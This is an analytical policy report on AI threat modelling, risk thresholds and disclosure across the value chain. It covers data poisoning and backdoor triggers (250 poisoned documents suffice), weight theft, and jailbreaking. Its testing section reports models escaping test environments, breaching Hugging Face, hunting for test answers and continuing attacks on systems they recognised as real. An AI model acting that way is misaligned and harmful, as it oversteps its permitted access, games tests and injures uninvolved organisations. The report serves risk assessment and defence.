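# Standard threat models, risk measurement and release thresholds across the AI value chain

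## The AI value chain and the vocabulary of risk

An AI product reaches its users through a value chain, which is the sequence of organisations that make, supply, adapt and use an AI system, and the work each does. Companies along the chain have to judge what harm the product could do and whether to pass the product on. They use threat models, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, to whom and under which conditions. They also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some publish thresholds, which are limits set in advance that trigger extra safety measures once a model passes them. The best-known thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and come from companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

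These thresholds do not match. Suppose that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run the same test and find that their models can break into reasonably well-defended computer networks end to end without human help. This ability would meet the "High" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It might not meet Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold, which requires that the model help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It would not meet any threshold at Anthropic, because version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has none for cyber risk, although Anthropic still tests for the ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these wordings and interprets them to mean that a model can meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if the companies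 agree on what it can do.

Outsiders have little information with which to compare the resulting decisions, because the companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can repeat and their leaders have final authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and a similar rule at Anthropic, where the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The rules also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework, so a threshold from that document means little without its date.

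### Who does what along the chain

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor, from the firms that supply computing power to the people who use the finished product. It does not list testing, integration with tools or deployment separately, but all three affect how much harm a model can do or how much anyone knows about it. This report therefore treats each of them as a separate stage and divides the chain into eight stages.

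| Stage | Who acts | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Website owners, annotators, firms that compile datasets | The material a model learns from, its labels, and later changes to the sources |
| Training and storage of weights | Model developers, with chip and cloud companies behind them | The model's abilities, its trained refusals, and who can copy it |
| Testing | Developers' own teams, government institutes, other outside evaluators | Which abilities come to light, and under what conditions |
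| Hosting and distribution | Model hubs, cloud platforms, app stores | Who can reach the model, and in what form |
| Modification | Downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals | New abilities, and whether the original safeguards survive |
| Integration with tools | Software firms, in-house technical teams | What the model can read and do: databases, web access, running code |
| Deployment | Hospitals, banks and other organisations that put the system to work | Its purpose, the people it affects, and human oversight |
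| Use | Employees and consumers | The requests, the information they add, and how far they trust the answers |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. A model becomes a system once someone adds tools, an interface and instructions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) treats the whole system as the thing to assess, since the surrounding software helps determine what the model can do in the world.

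A company may work at several stages of the value chain, or between them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) separates the actor, which is an organisation, from the role, which is what it does. It gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that label data, fine-tune models or monitor them for others. The role is the more useful unit for a threat model because a company controls different things in each of its roles. EU law also assigns duties by role. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers.

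Roles in the AI value chain can quickly overlap. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital negotiating for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals only with the integrator, the firm that configures the system, but the system also depends on the software's developers, the companies that host it and the creators of the underlying models. Once the integrator connects the chatbot to live admissions and patient records, the hospital also becomes a supplier of data, and errors in its records lead to errors in the advice. The system may also run on a specialised medical model and switch to a general one without notice whenever the medical model is unavailable. The hospital can demand an on-screen warning when that happens, but only if it knows that there are two models.

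Knowledge and control are therefore split among different actors. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes deployers as often smaller and less technically able than developers, although deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the system but may not know about failures that others found further up the chain.

Modification makes this worse, because no developer can test its model in every form it will later take. Modification includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into longer tasks). Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its abilities, and another in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened the safeguards. They also report that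 most of the enhancement techniques in one set of studies improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The model hub Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones.

### Threats to, through and from a system

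Some threats are aimed at the AI system itself. An attack at the data stage can take little effort. Many large training sets are lists of links to pages that other people host, and an attacker who re-registers an expired domain on such a list controls what the next person to download the dataset gets from that domain. Sheh and Geappen call this split-view data poisoning. Theft of the weights and tampering with the surrounding software are also threats to the system.

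Misuse is a threat carried out through an AI system. Anterola and colleagues define it as an AI system helping a person cause harm, such as by helping a criminal with a break-in. Misuse can occur even when nothing in the system is broken.

Harm can also come from a system with no attacker involved. A chatbot that summarises a consultation may invent a test result. A more capable system may take harmful steps that nobody requested. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services on which they rely.)

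Tampering and theft, misuse, and failures without an attacker all need threat models, but each requires different evidence. For tampering and theft, an analyst needs security records showing who can reach the weights, where the data came from and which intrusions the company has detected. For misuse, the analyst needs evidence about people outside the company, such as how many criminal groups are active, what they can already do and what the AI adds. When there is no attacker, there are no aims or resources to estimate, so the analyst needs to know how often the system misbehaves in ordinary work and how much damage its permissions allow when it does.

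The categories overlap in practice. A thief who copies a model's weights has attacked the system, and can then remove its refusals and use it to attack other people. It can also be hard to tell an attack from an accident. If a training set's contents have changed since last year, someone may have poisoned it, or the owners of the web pages may have replaced them without any harmful intent.

### Risk, baseline and threshold

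A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software. Risk is the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. Another common standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers the Guide 51 definition for the most advanced AI because the main purpose there is to protect people. Under that definition, benefits are considered later, when someone decides how much risk to accept.

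A likelihood estimate needs a unit. For example, the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For an AI system, the unit might be a year, an attempted attack or a single conversation, and analysts can compare two estimates only if both use the same unit. Severity is the size of the harm, which analysts may count in deaths, injuries or money.

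Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks commonly require developers to test capabilities before mitigation and then to analyze residual risk or make a reasoned case for safety afterwards. If one company publishes its inherent risk and another its residual risk, the second will look safer even when the two models are identical. Which risk counts as inherent or residual also changes along the chain, because the developer's residual risk is the integrator's starting point. The integrator may then add risk by connecting the model to something dangerous.

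Uplift is the change an AI system makes to a threat actor's reach, success or damage, relative to a baseline level of risk. The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift an analyst finds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available, and warns that this can make growing danger look normal. If each of five releases raises expected damage by 10% over the one before, together they raise it by 61% over the level before the first release, but no single comparison shows more than 10%. Even a single company's baseline can be unclear. Anterola and colleagues interpret Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a comparison with a world without generative AI, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the company judges its capability levels relative to "widely available"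 models.

Thresholds come in three kinds:

- A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.
- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safety measures become necessary, such as the Critical level for cybersecurity that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September 2026.
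- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept, for example a rule that a model may not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, since capabilities are easier to measure than risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that current compute and capability thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve, but barely address who further down the value chain is allowed to obtain those capabilities.

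### One score, several risks

That gap matters because a capability is not yet a risk. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

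What a score of 3 out of 10 means for safety depends first on who is using the model. If a group of experts already succeeds in three out of ten attempts at this kind of attack, the model may not improve their odds at all, though it may save them 20 hours per attempt and so let them attack more often. For a novice whose unaided chance is close to zero, the same score could mean a very large uplift, provided that he can set the model up as the testers did, by giving it access to the network and telling it explicitly what to do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that company thresholds often don't specify which of these users they refer to.

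The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The score is therefore fair evidence of the risk to a small firm with no security staff, but only weak evidence of the risk to a bank.

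The risk also depends on who can access the model, even though its score stays the same. If only the developer's employees and a few vetted security firms can use the model, most would-be attackers cannot. A public interface lets many more people in, but the developer can still watch for abuse and close accounts. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can do neither, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated attack software.

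Turning such a score into a decision that outsiders can check takes three steps. First, somebody has to describe the threat in a form that other companies can reuse, specifying the actor, the target and the access. Second, somebody has to estimate the risk, which Jackson and colleagues treat as mapping the path from hazard to harm and then assigning it a likelihood and a severity. They found no consensus on the best way to do this, even though the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods. Third, somebody has to set a threshold and apply it to the estimate, including when the estimate is poor and the model is otherwise ready for release.

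## Writing a threat model that others can reuse

A company can reuse someone else's threat model only if it can tell whether the threat applies to its own product. This is often hard because authors leave out what seemed obvious to them, such as who they expected to attack or which form of the AI system they meant. With a common record, every author would fill in the same fields.

Suppose a criminal group extorts small firms with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group gets help from an AI model by subscribing to an agent product, which is software that lets a model carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The company that sells the agent product buys access to the model from its developer, so the group never deals with the developer. The developer knows what the model can do but may not know who the agent company's customers are.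 The agent company knows its customers but has seen few of the developer's safety tests, and neither company knows much about the victims' networks.

### The fields of a common record

The record should give the stage of the value chain at which the threat arises. Otherwise, the developer and the agent company may each assume that the other is handling the problem, or both may count the same harm. The record should also name the asset or target, meaning whatever the attacker wants to damage, steal or control, which here is the small firm's files. An analyst who leaves this out could easily spend the whole budget guarding the model's weights, which these criminals don't need.

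Uplift depends on what the attacker could already do, so the record has to describe the threat actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that companies that assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". The record also has to say how the actor reaches the model. If it omits that the actor uses a monitored account, somebody may reuse the record for a model with downloadable weights, where the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

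It is easy to leave out the steps of an attack, because many attacks look alike in outline. Anterola and colleagues took step-by-step probabilities from Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and applied them to the takeover of a corporate network. In the ransomware study, AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code, whereas models in the simulated takeover had most trouble with moving between machines and getting data out. Anterola and colleagues point out this mismatch, which they could spot only because both sources listed their steps, and treat the resulting figure as a placeholder.

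A threat model should list existing controls and who runs each one. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the estimate covers inherent or residual risk, and an integrator may rely on a safeguard that its own changes have disabled.

A threat model needs to state the unit and time period it uses to measure harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk partly as $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare this figure with yearly totals, which come mostly from many small crimes, each far below $1 billion. They say that this is a rough comparison. If they had left out the time period, readers might well have concluded that the harm had crossed the law's threshold.

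One of the assumptions is the baseline, which differs between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its members' practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It reported that Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools. Other assumptions bias the result in one direction. For example, Anterola and colleagues set defenders' benefit from AI to zero, so anyone who reuses their totals as net harm will overstate it.

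Evidence can become outdated, so each piece needs a date and the record needs a version number. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's score on the simulated network attack rose from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10 in a later evaluation by the AI Security Institute. Anterola and colleagues use the later score, but a record that cites only "the institute's result" could mean either. The record also needs an owner who is responsible for correcting it and explaining why it changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and the final version did not. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

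For the ransomware example, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stage | Integration with tools, and use |
| Target | Files and business operations of firms with fewer than 250 employees |
| Threat actor | About five people who want money quickly. They can build software around a model and know the general methods of intrusion, but know little about any particular victim. They can spend $50,000 to $1 million |
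| Access | A paid account with the agent product, which passes requests to the developer's model. No access to the weights |
| Steps | Enter the network, spread through it, copy and lock files, demand payment |
| Existing controls | Developer: trained refusals, monitoring. Agent company: identity checks, limits on tools, closing accounts. Victim: software updates, backups |
| Harm and unit | US dollars lost by the victims, including ransom, repairs and lost business. Excludes losses to the two AI companies |
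| Time period | One year |
| Assumptions | The baseline is the same kind of group without AI assistance. Defenders gain nothing from AI. Criminals who lose their account do not move to another AI product |
| Evidence | Police, insurance and incident-response data on past attacks; tests of the model on simulated networks. Missing: how often criminals get past the agent company's identity checks |
| Owner | The agent company's security team, with test results from the developer |
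| Version | 1.0, October 2026. Review whenever the model, its tools or the terms of access change |

The record contains no probabilities. Analysts estimate them from the record, so two companies can accept the same record and still disagree about the probabilities. The last two assumptions are probably false, since defenders do use AI and a criminal who loses one account can open another elsewhere. But these assumptions keep a first estimate simple, and anyone who rejects them can see what to change.

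### What the existing vocabularies supply

Security teams already have several vocabularies for describing threats. Each can fill part of the record, but none describes the ransomware example well.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised for ordinary software, is a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than one should have). The agent company would probably find real weaknesses if it checked each component of its product against this list. But it would miss the ransomware group, because the group pays for an account and uses the product much as any customer does, without attacking the product itself.

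MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics that MITRE, a US non-profit, compiles from real incidents. It is most useful for the steps field, because it lets two companies use the same word for the same phase of an attack. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Zhang objects that these catalogues record past attacks, which makes them less suitable for attackers who have not acted yet. They also leave out accidents. Huwyler (2025) points out in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that ATLAS largely excludes failures with no attacker, such as bias or drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, published by a software security non-profit, lists weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which text that a model reads overrides its instructions.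 It helps developers of these applications decide which controls to check, but it doesn't cover other kinds of AI.

Three Intel employees make a more basic complaint about ATLAS. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue that working through attacks one at a time forces a company to reanalyse its product for each attack, and to see into every system the product depends on. They start from the assets instead. A defender lists the datasets, the model, its inputs and outputs, and its test results, then works out how each known weakness in the product could let someone read or alter them. When a new attack appears, the defender keeps this analysis and checks whether any of those weaknesses would give an attacker what the attack requires.

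This method suits a value chain because it doesn't require a company to inspect its suppliers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask the defender to state and justify a security assumption about a component bought from someone else. The agent company can't examine the developer's training data, but it can write down that it assumes nobody has tampered with the model, and why. However, the method covers only the AI system's assets, so it leaves out the files of a small firm that has never heard of the agent product.

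Huwyler's taxonomy is broader, with nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. The domains contain 53 sub-threats, and Huwyler links each domain to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational. The taxonomy is meant to give analysts scenarios to which they can assign frequencies and costs.

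To test the taxonomy, Huwyler sorted 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. All of them fitted, with 81 under misuse and 36 under unreliable outputs. This is limited evidence for the taxonomy, because a category as broad as "misuse" can absorb almost anything, and he reports no check on whether a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way. Some entries also overlap, so an analyst could count one event twice. For example, "tainted open-source models" come under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain. The ransomware example belongs under misuse, but none of the seven sub-threats there describes it. The closest is jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its refusals), but that is only a step the criminals might take. The five kinds of loss are business losses to the organisation that runs the AI system, so the victims' losses would appear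 only if they led to lawsuits or bad publicity.

A company could therefore take the attack steps for its threat model from ATT&CK and the assets from the Intel method, then use Huwyler's list to check for domains it had missed. None of the three provides a good way to describe the attacker.

### Describing the attacker

The best-known scale for attackers comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting model weights. As Zhang summarises it, the scale runs from amateurs (OC1) through professionals acting opportunistically (OC2), cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions (OC5). The scale also describes the resources attackers in each class have. An OC2 attacker, for example, might be one person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their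 own equipment.

Anterola and colleagues adapted RAND's scale into five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, which run from low-skilled criminals working in bulk to operators at the level of nation states. The tiers are numbered like RAND's classes, but they describe people who use AI against somebody else, whereas RAND's classes describe people who break into AI companies to steal weights.

A developer whose security would stop an OC3 attacker doesn't necessarily have AT3 criminals under control, because they don't have to break into the developer if they can buy a subscription. Conversely, insiders rank alongside crime syndicates in RAND's scale because an employee with the right password is a serious threat to the weights, but that password is no help in attacking a dentist's office. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in its framework. In a passage that Zhang quotes, the company says that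 the actors who would gain the most help with chemical, biological and similar weapons are unlikely to threaten its weights at the OC3 level.

Even the abbreviation "OC" has two meanings, "operational capacity" for Zhang and "offensive cyber" for Anterola and colleagues. The latter also place ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms in AT3 when they match scenarios to tests, but in AT2 when they divide up the world's cybercrime losses. They may have had different groups in mind, since the AT2 entry refers to affiliates, who typically carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply, but the labels alone don't show whether they did.

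Zhang proposes to replace the single scale with six: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers, 29 in all. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to over six months. The proposal is for every developer but mainly for those that release weights, because they can't recall a model if they later find they misjudged the attacker. Zhang finds that major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they consider.

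Separate scales show differences that a single label hides. One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised microbiologist with a university laboratory, months to spare and almost no money. The other, the basis for the ransomware record above, is a small criminal group with money and some skill with AI but little knowledge of its targets. A company might call both "moderately capable". But the microbiologist already has the expertise and would mostly want help with planning, whereas the criminals need information about their victims. A test of factual knowledge would therefore be more informative about the second risk than the first.

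The tiers are not yet reliable, however. Zhang describes the criminals' skill with AI as intermediate but gives them the "advanced" tier. They rent their infrastructure but get the tier for groups that own and control theirs. The microbiologist has barely used AI beyond consumer chatbots but gets the tier for people who run their own models. If the proposal's own examples don't match its definitions, two companies would probably place the same group differently. The time tiers also combine data on how long terrorists planned their attacks with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation and treats both as rough guides.

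The six scales also leave out the attacker's aims. A group seeking money will usually give up on a well-protected firm and try another, while a group with a grudge against that firm may not. For now, the actor field should describe the attacker in plain words, including its aims, and use tiers only as a supplement.

### Whether to fix the format now

Official standards have not established a common method for threat modelling. Huwyler, writing in November 2025, found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, required organisations to assess their risks but let them choose the method. NIST, the US standards agency, told organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to map and measure risks but did not prescribe how. Two organisations could therefore follow the same document and produce threat models that can't be compared. A closer precedent is STIX 2.1, a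 standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. It has fixed terms for twelve types of attacker and seven levels of sophistication, but Zhang considers these labels for sharing intelligence rather than a scale for setting up a test.

There is a decent case for leaving things this way, because methods are young and a standard could lock in a bad one. A standard could also encourage companies to complete the form and stop looking for other risks. They already put little effort into looking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none got more than 10%. The Frontier Model Forum also says that threats from autonomous AI behaviour still lack established methods of assessment, and a format designed around criminals and terrorists might fit those threats badly.

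Zhang replies that companies can share a way of describing attackers without agreeing on which attackers matter, and that sharing one makes their disagreements visible. He gives the example of six major agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. Each agency chose its own attributes to rate. Their ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and researchers had to build a common taxonomy afterwards to find out why. The example only partly supports him, because differences in what the agencies chose to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. Most of it would have remained even if they had all used the same list of attributes.

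The reply works for the record as long as only the fields are fixed, so that a company that discovers a new threat can describe it under "steps" in its own words. But the fields themselves reflect assumptions about how harm happens. "Threat actor" implies that there is one, which is false when an AI agent takes a harmful step that nobody requested. The record therefore has to allow "none" as an answer and leave room for information that doesn't fit the fields. With those two provisions, it seems better to fix the fields now than to wait, because adding a field later is easy, whereas nobody can go back and ask the person who wrote a three-year-old threat model what they had assumed about access.

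### What developers publish, and what they should withhold

Developers appear to know more about their threats than they publish. The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members and outside researchers build threat models. Some start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and ask how AI could contribute. Others start from a model's abilities and ask who could misuse them. They hold workshops and exercises with specialists and produce scenarios that specify the attacker's tasks, the abilities the attacker would exploit and the other tools involved. These details would fill in much of the record.

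The public frameworks include little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios describes the fully automated takeover of a corporate network protected by best-practice security. No company published scores for the probability or severity of its scenarios. The assessment covered only the frameworks, so companies may have disclosed more elsewhere or have better threat models in-house.

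Descriptions of attackers are just as sketchy. Zhang collected every one from twelve companies' policies as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a developer of coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which is specific enough to design a test around. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" actors without defining the term. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons.

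Companies' one good reason for holding back is that a detailed threat model can help the attackers it describes. Detailed steps can serve as instructions, and a frank list of controls shows where the gaps are. Evidence can be sensitive too, since Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that a model's test results can guide an attacker to its weak points. But it is hard to see how a criminal would profit from knowing the unit of harm, the time period, the baseline or the owner's name. The danger justifies withholding some fields, or parts of them, but not the whole record.

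This calls for tiered disclosure. Everyone would see a public version, business partners such as the agent company would also see which controls they are responsible for, and regulators and outside evaluators would see everything. Parts of this arrangement already exist. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs. Zhang suggests a public registry, with the dangerous details removed, where companies would file their attacker profiles before the test results are known so that they can't adjust the profiles to suit the results. The tier for business partners looks weakest. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary exchanges between developers, academics and governments, but a small agent company is unlikely to be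 included.

A company could also abuse the system by withholding information that is merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge an entry they haven't seen, so the public version should mark each withheld entry and name a body outside the company that has read it. In the ransomware record, the steps field could stay as it is, because it gives only four general phases that most newspaper readers would recognise. The results of any tests of the agent company's identity checks would go to the developer and the regulator, and the public version would show only that the tests took place and when.

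## Threats at each stage, from training data to use

The ransomware record covers a threat at two of the eight stages. Other threats arise at the remaining six, and the evidence about them varies widely. The best evidence on poisoned training data comes from laboratory experiments, and nobody knows how often attackers try it. Journalists have reported thousands of cases of harm in everyday use, but the total number of uses is unknown.

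### Training data

Anyone who can place text where a dataset compiler will collect it can try to change what a model learns. One aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally. The harm falls on whoever relies on the model, perhaps a company several stages further along the value chain that has never seen the training data.

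Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents were enough.

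The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models got more data, as they would in practice, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the model's text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

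A threat model for this stage should therefore count poisoned documents, because a percentage makes large models look safer than they are. Souly and colleagues began their experiment with the 250 documents already in the dataset. A real attacker would have to publish enough web pages for 250 of them to get through the developer's filters, and the researchers did not measure how many that would be.

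They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the safety training that developers carry out before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish does little damage, and a far more harmful one, such as one that makes an agent send files to a stranger, might take more documents to teach. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their result is strong evidence for one step of the pathway, in models smaller than the leading commercial ones, and an analyst needs separate estimates for the steps before and after it.

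Few people could supply those estimates. Sheh and Geappen distinguish between the creator of data, the aggregator who defines a collection, and the host who stores the data. A host may not know that its pages belong to a dataset, and an aggregator may not hold the pages. The host can see who edited a page and when, but only the developer knows which version went into training.

### Weights in training and storage

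Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring. The thief could be a foreign intelligence agency, a criminal group or an employee. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. RAND says only that a developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

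A security level is an expert judgement about a whole set of defences. RAND lists 38 distinct ways to gain access to a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribed staff and tampered hardware, and a developer that blocks 37 of them may still lose the weights through the remaining one. The level therefore does not give the annual probability of theft that a risk estimate needs. A company can still measure some things that make theft easier or harder, such as how many people and machines can read the complete weights, and how often hired attackers reach the weights in an exercise.

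Few thefts of model weights have been made public. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC, includes the leak of Meta's LLaMA model onto public platforms in 2023. Meta had been giving the weights to approved researchers, and the leak apparently came from one of those copies. If so, a higher security level for Meta's own servers would not have prevented it. Developers hold the records of intrusions and have little reason to publish them. A skilled thief may also leave no trace, so a lack of recorded intrusions is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

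### Testing

Developers test models to find out what harm they could do, but in July 2026 it emerged that some of these tests had caused harm. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

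Fortune (2026) reported that models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and its agents had also reached other outside systems.

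OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told they had none, but the connection was open.

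| Model | Runs | What it reached | How the run went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of live data | It continued the attack after its written reasoning had identified the system as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 real systems that ran a malicious software package it had published | Its written reasoning raised the possibility of a real attack, then wrongly settled on a simulation |
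| An internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | It stopped once its written reasoning had identified the target as real |

Six runs in 141,006 is an average of about one in 23,500 across many different scenarios, so it does not give the chance that any particular test will go wrong. Four of the six runs came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the rate there was almost certainly much higher. Counting runs is also a poor way to measure harm, since one of the six affected 15 systems. The time to detection may be more informative. The earliest breach dates from April, but Anthropic did not find it until 24 July, and the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing.

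Testing needs its own threat model because the usual entries for threat actor, targets and controls don't fit. Nobody wanted to harm these organisations, so there was no threat actor in the usual sense, although the testers had told the models to attack something. The possible targets include anyone with a computer on the internet. Developers often switch off safeguards during a test to measure what the underlying model can do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. A model under test can therefore be more dangerous than the version that customers get. Testers must decide how securely to contain it before they know how capable it is, so they have to plan for the strongest ability it might plausibly have.

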